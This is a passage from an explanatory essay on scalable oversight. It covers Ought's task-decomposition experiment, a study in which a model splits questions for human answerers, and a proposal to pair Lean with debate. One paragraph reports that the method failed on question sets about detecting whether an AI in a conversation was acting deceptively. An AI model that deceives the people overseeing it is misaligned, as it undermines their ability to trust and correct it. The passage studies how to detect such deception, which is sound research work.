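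The rules can be exact because each formal inference comes with all the context it needs. Its assumptions are listed, and the program can look up the definition of every term. Ordinary prose doesn't come with this context. Another of the reviews, from Ebert's site, describes a decent woman called Ruth who deals with a racist at work, gets stuck in traffic and has a plot twist spoiled by a stranger in a bar. No single sentence says much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable. To give a judge everything relevant to such a claim, Ought might have had to show them the whole review, and then it would no longer be dividing the work.

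Whoever divides the work also needs to know what matters. In Ought's experiment, someone who had read the whole review divided the work. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had a model, GPT-5-mini, divide questions it was unsure about. People saw all the parts and answered the ones where the model had least confidence, and the model then combined the answers. Compared with people working unaided, accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long passages and by 10 on factual questions that call for a search. The model supplied many of the partial answers, so the people were not responsible for all of the gain.

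There was no gain on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model divided up the subject of each conversation instead of the question of whether the AI in it was acting deceptively. People could therefore answer every part correctly without answering that question.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for those that rest on uncertain evidence. Many practical arguments contain both kinds of subclaim. If a model argues that a dose of a drug is safe, Lean could confirm that the dose follows from the stated assumptions about the patient. Someone who knows the patient would still have to say whether the assumptions are true and whether an important one is missing.
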